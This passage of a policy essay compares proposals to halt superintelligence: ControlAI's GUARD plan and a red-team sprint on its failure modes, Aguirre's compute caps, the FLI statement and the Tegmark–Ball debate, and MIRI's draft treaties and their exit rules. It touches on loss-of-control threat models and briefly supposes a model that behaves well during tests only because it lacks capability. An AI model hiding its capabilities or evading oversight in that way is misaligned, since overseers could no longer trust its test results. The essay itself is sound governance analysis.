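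Miotti never drew that conclusion, and his reasons for having GUARD suggest he might resist it. The first is the danger of losing control of an advanced system, which a mature science would reduce. The second is misuse, which he said "will not go away" once people can control AI. The third is that whoever controls AI that can automate large amounts of labour will have enormous economic and military power, so GUARD is meant to commit credibly to sharing the benefits with everyone. This reason grows stronger in Phase 2, when the technology starts to produce economic returns.

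It is therefore unclear whether GUARD's exclusivity would end. Neither the summary nor the interview gives an end date or a condition for ending it, and two of the three reasons for the exclusivity would still apply if the plan succeeded. If nobody acted, GUARD would keep its band. One reader suggests that GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions, as companies do, which might make it more productive and more acceptable to industry. That would also entrench the exclusivity further, because shareholders who had paid for a monopoly would want it to last.

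### How the treaty could fail in China

In June 2025, ControlAI and Apart Research, an AI safety research group, held a sprint in which participants red-teamed the plan, looking for ways it could fail. One participant tested Phase 0 against Chinese politics and found four assumptions that might not hold.

A Narrow Path assumes that regulators can be independent of politics. Chinese regulators face pressure from central government, local government and business, and the participant cites failed attempts to regulate the power industry independently in the early 2000s and the halted stock market listing of the finance company Ant Group in 2020. Without anyone repudiating the treaty, a regulator might under-report one training run, then accept one doctored test, and the concessions would add up until a laboratory was close to superintelligence. The suggested remedy is to require competence and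 outside verification instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry works tolerably well on those terms, with international inspectors operating alongside two agencies within Party-led ministries.

Local officials are the next weak point, because Beijing relies on them for much day-to-day enforcement but rewards them for economic growth. During the air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. They stopped only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. Officials in a province with a prized AI company would have the same motive to control what inspectors saw.

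The third assumption is that companies will police themselves through review boards and compliance staff. The retailer Pinduoduo released apps that exploited weaknesses in Android to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps, and its internal overseers were too weak to stop it. In the participant's scenario, a laboratory trains several models below the threshold, partly on grey-market chips, passes its audit, and then merges them into something far more capable. Merging separately trained models seldom works that well, but a more ordinary point in the same study is harder to answer. The Chinese models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 were approaching the performance of much larger Western models with far less training computation.

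Finally, a state's reasons for joining may not last. China has depended on foreign chips and would lose access to them if it defected, but that loss matters less as Chinese factories become able to make their own. The participant applies the same argument to the United States, which is already more self-sufficient. In the scenario, one of the two countries begins openly backing a laboratory that has military ties and skirts the treaty's rules, and the other responds in kind.

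The first three failures could begin on the day the treaty takes effect, but inspectors can learn to catch them, as Beijing's pollution teams eventually did. The fourth gets worse with time, which matters for a plan that has to hold for twenty years. That period spans four Chinese five-year plans and five American presidential terms, and both countries would have the least to lose by leaving during the later ones.

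Lasting twenty years requires a very low risk of failure each year. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 5% chance of a breach serious enough to let somebody build superintelligence. The chance of getting through ten years without one is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the chance of getting through twenty is about 36%. For a 90% chance of lasting twenty years, the yearly risk would have to be about half a percent. ControlAI's claim that its measures "should prevent anyone" from building superintelligence for that long therefore implies a yearly failure rate that few arms control agreements could guarantee.

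The participant criticises the plan for not addressing defection by states until Phase 1, after the treaty system is in place, and wants the inducements offered at the start. These include senior roles in GUARD and members' exclusive use of the best models that have passed safety tests. Such inducements work only while GUARD has something a state can't easily make for itself. If GUARD's exclusivity ended, members would have less reason to stay under the other rules, so the people running the treaty would have both diplomatic and technical motives for prolonging the exclusivity.

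In another entry in the sprint, *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson T (2025) reviewed all six Phase 0 policies and reached a similar view of the incentives, finding too little to persuade states to sign, as well as vague definitions and technically weak rules on capabilities. Giftson T would add a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. The end of that moratorium is conditional, and proposing it as an addition makes little sense if Phase 0 was already a moratorium of that kind.

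### ControlAI's proposals since 2025

ControlAI's next campaign left out both GUARD and the twenty years. In its March 2025 submission to the US government, the group recommended that Congress turn the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, into a regulator with "permanent statutory authorization". The regulator would issue the licences and enforce the Phase 0 prohibitions, to which ControlAI added an explicit ban on superintelligence. Neither the licences nor the prohibitions have an end date. Internationally, ControlAI asked for a deal in which countries such as Britain, France and China would adopt American standards and help pay for security, but it did not mention a shared laboratory.

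The audience may explain some of these omissions. The administration had just ordered officials to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, and it would have been hard to persuade it to accept an international unit with better models than any American company. But the omissions recur in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief written for any country. It has the same licences, four prohibitions and board to set thresholds, but it also omits GUARD and states no duration.

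Both documents are essentially Phase 0 without the twenty-year figure. They date from the period of ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a campaign begun in March 2025 to draft policies against superintelligence and tell everyone relevant in the democratic process about them. A group working through national legislatures has little use for a laboratory that belongs to Phase 1, so the fact that both documents omit it is only weak evidence that ControlAI has abandoned it. The US submission still cites *A Narrow Path* as the group's comprehensive proposal.

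ControlAI's argument has nevertheless shifted. In the submission, it objects to AGI as well as superintelligence, compares building it to building a doomsday machine, and insists that "no private person, company, or government" should try to develop superintelligence. GUARD might technically comply, since it would stop before superintelligence. Yet a tool able to automate most labour is close to what many people mean by AGI, and ControlAI would have to explain why an international institution may build something it has compared to a doomsday machine.

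ControlAI's later work continues to seek a general prohibition. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes legislation that would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, restrict its precursors, and have Britain start leading negotiations for an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the bill in parliament as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

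*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a more confrontational version, in which a coalition of middle-sized states would deter anyone, including superpowers, from building superintelligence. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, attributes the paper to ControlAI and Miotti's former employer Conjecture. He calls it admirably honest about what such a policy would take, including threats to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure, but sees no way the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy. The inducements the China study recommended would at least have given a superpower something to gain by staying in. Without GUARD, the coalition would have to rely much more on threats.

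## Keep the Future Human and prohibition until consensus

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and the co-founder and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, endorses *A Narrow Path* and its single international developer in a footnote, though he expects that plan to need even more political will than his own. His plan has no exclusive developer. It would cap computation for everyone and leave the work below the cap to companies and national regulators. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), Aguirre first called for an "indefinite hard limit" on the computation used to train a neural network. He expanded the argument into a longer essay, *Keep the Future Human*, in March 2025.

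### What lies outside the Gates

Aguirre's "Gates" separate AI that people can probably manage from AI they would probably lose control of. In 2023 he put anything significantly more capable than the best models of the day in the second group. In 2025 he put full AGI there, which he defines more strictly than most people do. A full AGI could learn new skills and, unlike any single human, perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts.

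Aguirre expects people to argue about when a system counts as AGI, so he also reads the letters as autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is outside the Gates when it is strong in all three. AlphaFold is highly intelligent but narrow, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and GPT-4 was general but neither expert nor very autonomous. Aguirre calls systems that stay inside the Gates, under human control, Tool AI, and he thinks they could deliver nearly everything people want from the technology. He admits that the line is hard to maintain, because pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous.

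### The four measures and the two caps

In *How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre first proposes that developers report the computation used for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in operation. They could begin with good-faith estimates but would later have to supply cryptographic proof.

The second measure would have every country hosting AI systems impose two hard caps. One limits the total computation behind any AI output to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the other limits the rate of computation while a system produces outputs to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Both are starting values, "adjustable as appropriate".

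The first cap is a thousand times MAGIC's limit, and no known system had reached it when Aguirre wrote. It also includes more computation than an ordinary training threshold does. If a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs, the large model's computation counts towards the small one's total, so developers can't avoid the cap through distillation.

The second cap limits how fast an AI can run. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 model used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in the ARC-AGI reasoning test, and that a competent person needs 10 to 100 seconds per puzzle. To match that pace, o3 would need about 10²⁰ FLOP per second. By these estimates, the cap would have limited o3 to roughly human speed on such puzzles, though a more efficient model could solve them faster under the same cap.

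The third measure would make anyone who builds or runs a system strong in all three properties liable for the harm it does, whether or not they were at fault. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. The fourth measure is licensing, in tiers that get stricter as systems get more capable.

The licensing rules are looser than the essay's "we must not build AGI" would suggest. Before training a full AGI that stays under both caps, a developer would need its national authority to approve a safety and security plan. To deploy the system, it would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level and build in a shutdown switch that nobody could remove. Aguirre hopes the liability rules will deter companies from trying until they can meet that standard. But any company that met it could get a licence, whereas MAGIC offered outsiders no way to qualify.

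### Who may go past the caps

Above either compute cap, the rule for both training and deployment is "Prohibited pending international agreed lift of compute cap". One developer's proof is not enough to lift this general prohibition, and Aguirre lists no exemption for governments, armies or an international project.

Aguirre sketches in an appendix how the cap might be lifted. The United States would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed the cap, and would start registering large runs within about a year. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and the other countries that can make advanced chips. A new agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set limits in discussion with its member states, and these would be legally binding in each of them. The agency could lower a cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that was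 "deemed safe and advisable". Aguirre gives no voting rule, so it's unclear whether one country could block a change.

A raised cap would apply to everybody, so an international laboratory would have to wait for the same decision as a private company and would gain no monopoly from it. Aguirre isn't hostile to such a laboratory, and he can imagine AGI going well if people built it carefully, with many stakeholders agreeing on how to govern it, and kept it from developing into superintelligence. But he thinks present circumstances rule that out, and he notes that no "CERN for AI" exists or is on the horizon.

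### For how long

Aguirre never gives a date, but he returns to the question of duration throughout the essay, both in the earlier version and in *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human on what to build instead.

| Where | What must happen first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 essay, on superhuman systems | People judge them sufficiently safe, preferably provably | Humanity, "as a species" |
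| *Engineering the future*, on not replacing humans "at least for a while!" | Nothing specified | Nobody named |
| *Engineering the future*, on the benefits of waiting | AGI can be built in a "guaranteed safe and beneficial way" | Nobody named |
| *How to not build AGI*, on liability | A company can make full AGI trustworthy, safe and controllable | The company, at its own legal risk |
| *How to not build AGI*, on the longer term | Deep scientific understanding and an inclusive global discussion | "We" |
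| Closing pages | Strong safety guarantees and a global dialogue | "We" |
| Appendix on closing the Gates | A higher cap is safe and advisable | The agency, with the member states |
| Same appendix, on the first American pause | Other countries refuse to take similar steps | The United States |
| Appendix on safety tiers | An international agreement to lift the cap | The states, presumably |

Most of these passages express an intention. Aguirre wants humanity to wait and to keep the option of going further, and his aside "at least for a while!" reflects that. Even "indefinite" in the 2023 essay means that he set no end date, since the same essay allows people to change their minds later.

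The caps themselves have a conditional end. In the appendices, Aguirre sets out what has to happen and gives an agency the job of judging whether it has. The condition is soft, since he offers the whole scheme as one example of how to proceed and suggests raising the cap "at say the level of provable safety guarantees", where "say" leaves the standard of proof open. If the agency does nothing, the caps stay. The American pause is the exception, since it could end because other countries had refused to join, even without progress on safety.

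The condition may be impossible to meet for superintelligence. Aguirre compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors, and he thinks the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact". He still hopes that very different methods might produce a general intelligence with provable safety properties. He also allows for another way the prohibition could end, in which people decide that machines would run the world better and treat humans well, and hand control to them.

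Better algorithms would weaken these caps, as they would any fixed threshold. If algorithms improved at the rate found in an image recognition study that Aguirre cites, the agency would have to cut the training cap about a hundredfold in five years, to 10²⁵ FLOP, to keep the same capabilities outside the Gates.

### The statement of October 2025

Seven months after the essay, the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in". plex (2025) shared the text on 22 October in *Statement on Superintelligence*. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. More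 than 32,000 people had signed by the time the blogger thezvi wrote about it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

In March 2023 the institute asked for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The new statement specifies no length of time and does not create an exclusive developer, so it is another general prohibition.

The statement's wording is stricter than most summaries of it. The phrase "not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary, but it does not require anyone to lift the prohibition once both are met. The institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "until" instead, which suggests that meeting them would be enough. The announcement also defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive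 tasks", while the text introducing the statement uses "essentially all". A model that outperformed everyone at mathematics, law and programming but was very bad at running a business might meet the first definition but not the second.

### Who would certify the two conditions

The statement doesn't specify a judge for either condition. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute with Aguirre and others, suggested one in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write America's AI Action Plan. Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* records that Tegmark wants something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Companies would submit evidence, and independent experts with no financial stake would weigh it. This procedure is workable, but a panel's approval isn't the same as broad scientific consensus, since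 the FDA can approve a drug that many doctors distrust.

Public buy-in is even harder to judge. Hardin reports an American poll in which 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark infers from the 5% figure that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which counts everyone who didn't choose the status quo as an opponent of the race. If people can read one poll so differently, they will struggle to agree on what counts as "strong" support. A worldwide prohibition would also need the views of people outside the United States, and the statement doesn't specify whose buy-in counts.

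The 64% might change their minds if the scientists did, but many signatories might not, because safety was only one of their reasons. Tegmark told Ball that Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders worried about workers depending on handouts, and that religious leaders feared for human dignity. Proof that a superintelligence would obey its owners would not address either concern.

Suppose a company wants to train GPT-7, a hypothetical model that Ball used in the debate. It would solve mathematical problems that have gone unsolved for centuries, and it would be better than any human at law and programming. The company's evidence that GPT-7 can be controlled is that GPT-6 passed every test of control. Seven in ten researchers are persuaded. The rest object that GPT-6 may have behaved well only because it wasn't capable enough to do anything else, and that the test results may not carry over to GPT-7.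 Training GPT-7 would settle the question, but the law forbids it. The company calls seven in ten a broad consensus, the dissenters disagree, and nobody has the authority to decide who is right.

Meanwhile a poll finds 60% of the public in favour. Then a trade union publishes a forecast of job losses, and support falls to 45%. The company changes the design to protect jobs, and the safety researchers reasonably ask for new evidence about it. The prohibition can stay in place this way for as long as companies keep proposing new models, even if everyone acts in good faith.

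For Ball, the problem was who gets the vote. He thought that nine Supreme Court justices would all say no if asked whether GPT-7 was likely to take over the world, but that a panel with union representatives might block the model if asked whether it would be good for the economy. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, and said he would be happy to begin with one light requirement, a quantitative case that the system won't overthrow the government.

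One of thezvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever. That suspicion is reasonable when a text contains no procedure for deciding whether its conditions have been met, though the comparison is a little unfair, since nobody made those inventions pass such a test in advance.

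### The burden of proof

Ball most disliked the clause that lets the prohibition end, and said he would have kept quiet if the statement had opposed superintelligence forever. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI and had assumed the clause was there to win over people like Ball. Ball argued that nobody can show a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one, a difficulty the 2023 compute-cap treaty also faced. Under a ban, only a "specially sanctioned group" could do that, perhaps a global cartel of governments, so on his view the group would have a monopoly as soon as it tried to meet the condition for ending the ban.

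Tegmark's best answer is that the people who want to build superintelligence should have to show that it is safe enough. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must first convince experts, with calculations, that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Nobody has to define every safe reactor in advance, and any company may try, so there is no monopoly. Under a rule like this, developers have to wait while scientists disagree about safety, whereas without one they can go ahead. Tegmark thinks little would be lost by waiting, since controllable tools would keep improving, and he would gladly take a safe superintelligence in 20 years over a rushed one in three. He also expects the burden of proof to change what companies work on. He guesses that leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety, far less than drug companies spend on clinical trials and safety.

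This is a good defence of a vague first condition. If GPT-7's developers can't persuade the last three researchers in ten, a delay is acceptable when the possible mistake is permanent. How acceptable depends on the odds, and the two men's estimates were thousands of times apart. Tegmark put the chance of losing control without regulation above 90%, while Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that killed large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, an introduction to the same debate by a podcaster who had signed the statement, notes that Ball later said he had made the number up on the spot.

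Ball also made the more practical objection that general-purpose AI doesn't yet have standards like those in aviation. Regulators there check turbine blades and other parts against standards that took decades of experience to write, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. Tegmark replied that regulators could ask for an overall failure rate and let companies work out how to achieve it, as they do with reactors, but this still requires somebody to choose the rate.

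The argument gives much less support to the second condition, public consent. A company can give a panel its test results but not the public's consent, and it would be odd to fault its engineers for that. Tegmark said the statement was deliberately vague. Campaigners against child labour didn't begin by defining "child" or "labour", and he wanted to build the political will first so that experts could then work out the law. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have since drafted a treaty that would implement such a prohibition.

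## MIRI's draft treaties and the question of an exit

MIRI, a nonprofit founded in 2000, worked for most of its history on the technical problem of making advanced AI safe. In 2023 it began to turn towards policy and public communication, and its researchers have since written two full texts of an agreement against superintelligence. The first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would wipe out humanity. The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, came from MIRI's Technical Governance Team in November. The Future of Life Institute's October statement left open who would lift a prohibition, whereas MIRI's texts include voting rules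 that determine who would have to agree.

### What both texts forbid

Both texts prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as MAGIC's. They also prohibit post-training, or modifying an existing model, when it uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Training runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit, and many of these are free to download. MIRI would let people keep using them but not substantially improve them.

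The September treaty's rules for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are fairly relaxed. A state reports the run in advance, and the developer may go ahead if the new international agency hasn't replied within 30 days, though the agency can ask for more time as often as it likes. Under the November agreement, an American and a Chinese inspector, both at the data centre, must approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.

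Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so anyone cheating with an unmonitored cluster of that size could make only slow progress.

Better algorithms would undo this, as they would any fixed threshold. Even at the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, after four years somebody could match the result of the two-year run in nine days. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. A halt that may last decades therefore needs limits on research as well as training.

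Article VIII contains those limits. The September version restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models, all work on kinds of AI other than machine learning, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. The November version restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and it encourages applied work such as drug discovery. In both, an international division sorts restricted research into Controlled work, which continues under monitoring, and Banned work. Inspectors could interview researchers and track where they worked and, in the September version, their whereabouts.

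How intrusive a halt had to be would depend on when it began. In August 2025 MIRI's researchers judged that people could run existing models without much danger of advancing towards superintelligence, so they focused on restricting training. They warned that a halt starting after AI could substantially automate AI research would also have to control how people use models. Models have improved a great deal since that assessment.

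### A general prohibition that could become a monopoly

Both texts create a body that may inspect data centres, test other people's models and develop better monitoring tools, but has no mandate to train frontier models of its own. In the September treaty, this is the International Superintelligence Agency. A fifteen-member Executive Council oversees it, and a Director-General runs its technical staff. The November agreement replaces the agency with a Coalition Technical Body, also under a Director-General, which answers to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China.

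Both the draft treaty and the draft agreement can let others carry out training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Article IV allows exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities" that the Director-General considers safe. Under the treaty, two-thirds of the Council must agree to an exemption. Under the agreement, the technical body grants it, and the United States or China can veto it.

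Both draft plans prohibit everyone from exceeding the limit without a licence, and neither gives a named developer a standing right to exceed it. The authority could still create something close to exclusivity by licensing one applicant and refusing the rest, because neither text requires it to treat applicants alike. If the United States and China set up a joint laboratory and the technical body exempted it, the laboratory could lawfully train at 10²⁶ FLOP. A French company that did the same without authorisation would be presumed under Article II to be trying to build superintelligence. Article XII would then let other states respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

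Article I bars each state from developing superintelligence "by any means" and requires it to prevent anyone else from doing so within its borders. An exemption can therefore cover a very large model but not a superintelligence. This would hold even if the international authority ran the project itself, because its computers would have to be in some state's territory.

The globally monitored AI project that Scher and colleagues suggest as one condition for lifting the restrictions could more easily lead to a lasting monopoly. The project would need an exemption for any large training run while the limits still applied to everyone else. Scher and colleagues don't specify who would own it or how soon other developers could follow, and they may not have meant it to have a monopoly.

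### "Unlimited duration" and "potentially decades"

Under Article XV of both texts, the agreement "shall be of unlimited duration". MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the November agreement covers all fifteen articles but describes Article XV only as a process for withdrawal, without mentioning that the agreement has no end date.

MIRI does not want the prohibition to be permanent. The November report calls for a halt until superintelligence "can be developed safely", and both preambles state the aim of preventing it "under present conditions". But the condition for ending the prohibition appears only in the commentary. The operative articles contain no safety test and no date for applying one, so the prohibition would be legally open-ended.

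The commentary lists several possible conditions besides the monitored project. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would need a years-long record of solving problems in their field. Experts would have to agree on which methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and they might also want solutions to unemployment or concentrated power. Scher and colleagues offer these as suggestions and leave the details open to debate.

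MIRI expects all this to take "potentially decades", though this is more a planning assumption than a forecast. Nobody knows how hard alignment is. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so MIRI would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can later cut short. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, MIRI thinks leaders would want years to deal with the other problems.

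One critic accepted that the world might need to halt for decades but objected that the report doesn't separate this from the claim that it does need to. The objection is fair, and it matters because a government that accepted only that a long halt might be needed could reasonably sign up for five years and ask for a new decision at the end.

### Off Switch and Halt

The halt originates in an earlier MIRI report, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which compares four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher favour "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. Countries could do this before agreeing that a halt was necessary, since even people who doubt the danger might want the option.

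MIRI's *Summary* of that report describes how countries might then use the switch. An AI disaster could frighten them into a short pause, or they could pause without waiting for a disaster. They would use the pause to put a long-term moratorium in place. The moratorium would give researchers time to understand AI systems and everyone else time to adapt to lost jobs and new weapons. People could still use narrow AI for problems in biology and medicine.

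Barnett and Scher rate this scenario as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium-risk for locking in a bad political order. They rate an American national project to win the race as high-risk on all of these except misuse. Their halt would last until the field has "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk", after which a more mature field would develop the technology cautiously and in a coordinated way. They list "Not a complete strategy" among the scenario's drawbacks, and their research agenda includes the question of what a successful end state would be.

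The November agreement has a slightly fuller answer, in an appendix that lays out six stages. The early stages are concrete and include secure lines between American and Chinese officials and yearly confidential disclosures about powerful systems. The agreement comes into force in Stage Four. In Stage Five, the world works on alignment, misuse, economic disruption and concentration of power. Stage Six, "Safe implementation of superintelligence", has one bullet point, in which the world implements the solutions it has found. No one is assigned to certify that Stage Five is complete. Scher and colleagues present the sequence as hypothetical.

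MIRI deliberately said little about the later stages. The notes to the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explain that agreement on how AI development should eventually continue looked like an additional, difficult step. Countries can agree to stop racing without it and negotiate the rest separately. This is sensible diplomacy, but a state that signed would give up a technology now in return for a negotiation that might never happen.

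### Withdrawal and review

Article XV of MIRI's draft agreement lets a state withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". During those months, the state must hand its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment over to approved control or permanently disable them. After it withdraws, other states may still take action against it if it tries to build superintelligence. The United States, by contrast, was free to build missile defences once it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

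It's hard to see how anyone would enforce this against a superpower. The drafters mention stronger measures they chose not to include, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres. One reader asked what superpower would give up power it could never take back. A member of the MIRI team expressed little confidence in these particular terms and expected states to negotiate them heavily. But they thought countries would still want to be in the agreement, because those outside would lose access to AI chips.

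Article XIV provides for a review conference after three years and every three years after that. The conference checks that the purposes of the preamble "are being realized", that is, that the prohibition is working. It could also discuss whether the world still needs the prohibition, but nothing requires it to, and it cannot change the rules on its own.

MIRI's draft treaties borrow the idea of regular reviews from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but not its duration clause. That clause required NPT members to meet after 25 years and decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a further fixed period. They met in 1995 and made it permanent. A similar clause in MIRI's texts would have set a date for deciding whether to extend them, and it would have had a strong precedent in arms control.

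### Who would have to vote for what

On the forum LessWrong, critics complained that MIRI's plan has no exit. They mostly wanted to keep developing AI slowly under international control, the approach set out in AI 2040. A defender replied that the governing body provides the exit. Once researchers start to produce credible safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough), the body can judge them and change the rules. The defender argued that anything more specific written today would be guesswork, and that the decision should be left to people who will know more.

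Whether the body really can change the rules depends on which rule is at issue.

| Change | September 2025 treaty | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt one project from the 10²⁴ limit | The Director-General considers it safe and two-thirds of the Council agree | The technical body grants it and neither the US nor China vetoes it |
| Raise the limit for everyone | The Director-General proposes it and a majority of the Council agrees | The technical body changes it and neither the US nor China vetoes it |
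| Permit a banned line of research | The Director-General proposes it and a majority of the Council agrees | The technical body changes it and neither the US nor China vetoes it |
| Permit superintelligence | A third of the parties agree to consider an amendment and no party objects to it | The US and China agree to an amendment |
| Nobody acts | The prohibition continues | The prohibition continues |

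Raising the limit under the treaty takes only a simple majority of the Council members voting. Eight votes are enough if all fifteen members vote, and six are enough if only the quorum of ten takes part. Exempting a single medical project takes more votes than raising the limit for everyone. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five of the seats but have no vetoes, so the ten elected members could outvote them.

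The difficulty comes earlier, because the treaty makes the Director-General responsible for proposing such changes. The Director-General might refuse to propose a higher limit even if a majority wanted one, and removing that person takes a two-thirds vote. Six members could therefore keep a reluctant Director-General in office until the end of a four-year term.

Changing the November agreement would require persuading fewer people, and Scher and colleagues kept the number low so that the agreement could change quickly. They also expect that the Council may admit other powerful states, each with a veto, and every added veto would make the limits harder to lift. If each member independently had an 80% chance of supporting some relaxation, two members would both support it 64% of the time, but ten would all support it only about 11% of the time.

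Both texts also have an emergency procedure. The Director-General can change a limit at once if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The procedure is presumably meant for lowering limits after an unexpected advance. If the Council deadlocks, the old limit returns, and under the November agreement either superpower could cause a deadlock on its own.

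None of these routes leads to superintelligence, which Article I forbids regardless of how much computation it takes. Both texts define superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because the definition depends on what a system could do, the ban would cover even a superintelligence that everybody agreed was benevolent or that had a perfect safety case, and permitting one would require amending Article I.

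Any state party can block an amendment to the September treaty. An amendment must be "accepted by all State Parties (with no negative votes)", or the Council can recommend it and it passes if no state rejects it within 90 days. The draft presents this as following the NPT, whose rule it describes as a majority of the parties, but the draft's own rule is much stricter. One government could keep the prohibition in force because it feared for its workers, or because it wanted a concession on something unrelated. The defender's reply fails here because the Council can recommend an amendment but can't adopt one over a state's objection.

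The reply is stronger against the November agreement, where amendments "become effective upon consensus of the Executive Council". Other members may suggest amendments, but the Council doesn't have to adopt them. The United States and China could quickly end the prohibition if both wanted to. But two governments that agree to lift a prohibition can nearly always do so, with or without a standing body, so this barely counts as an exit plan. The same two votes could also permit an American and Chinese project to build superintelligence while the ban continued for everyone else. That would be exclusivity in the full sense, imposed without a vote by the excluded states.

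Under the November rules, a team with a promising new design would first need the research division to classify its work as Controlled instead of Banned, and then need the technical body to add its method to the approved list. To train above 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need an exemption, and then written approval from the American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. If the result might be a superintelligence, it would also need an amendment. Either superpower could stop the team at any of these steps, and neither would have to give a reason related to safety.

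The defender is right that detailed criteria written in 2025 would probably look foolish in 2045, but a treaty can leave the criteria open and still fix who must consider them and when. Finke's interim agreement does roughly this. MIRI's draft could require the technical body to report every six years on whether the conditions for lifting the prohibition had been met, and the Council to vote on the report. Even if the Council voted no each time, members would know when the next vote was.

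### Whether a halt would produce the evidence to end it

One critic objected more to the halt itself than to the voting rules. The complaint, which resembled Dean Ball's, was that a halt would hold back the experiments on which a safety case depends and deprive alignment researchers of capable models as assistants. The critic wanted these researchers to work with the most capable models that people could safely control. The critic also pointed out that if the governing body started to approve AI development, the world would return to the controlled development that the critics had wanted all along.

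The defender expected the governing body to allow this. A government safety team that ran out of computing power could petition the body, which would ask independent researchers whether the need was real and then commission a data centre. Both texts would permit something like it, since they list safety evaluations among their exemptions. But they treat it as an exception, while the critics would make it the basis of the whole plan.

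Scher and colleagues want to keep it exceptional because the first AIs to match human researchers may not be good enough to solve alignment quickly, and AIs that are good enough may be too dangerous to build before somebody has solved it. Researchers would also need the early systems either to share their goals or to do useful work while monitored and restricted, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anybody could be confident of either. If they are right, more capable models would add danger without shortening the halt much, but if they are wrong, the agreement would restrict the fastest way of meeting its own conditions. Neither side had evidence that could settle this question, which affects how long a halt would have to last more than the voting rules do.

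Both sides expected people to build superintelligence eventually. A member of the MIRI team called the agreement the second-to-last step before progress resumes, and the defender noted that MIRI would regard never building superintelligence as a catastrophe in itself. One idea is to wait until technology has made people more intelligent and then have them work on alignment. The critic found this appealing but doubted that an agreement would last long enough. Such regimes had often broken down in the critics' war games.

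In a later post about countries that refuse to join, MIRI points out that AI chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country cut off from new ones would gradually lose the ability to train large models. This helps against small holdouts, but less against a member with its own chip factories. Scher and colleagues accept that secret state projects could cause the agreement to collapse before anyone has met its conditions. Leaders who suspected such a project would have to weigh the danger of leaving it alone against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

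## Projects modelled on CERN and other European bodies

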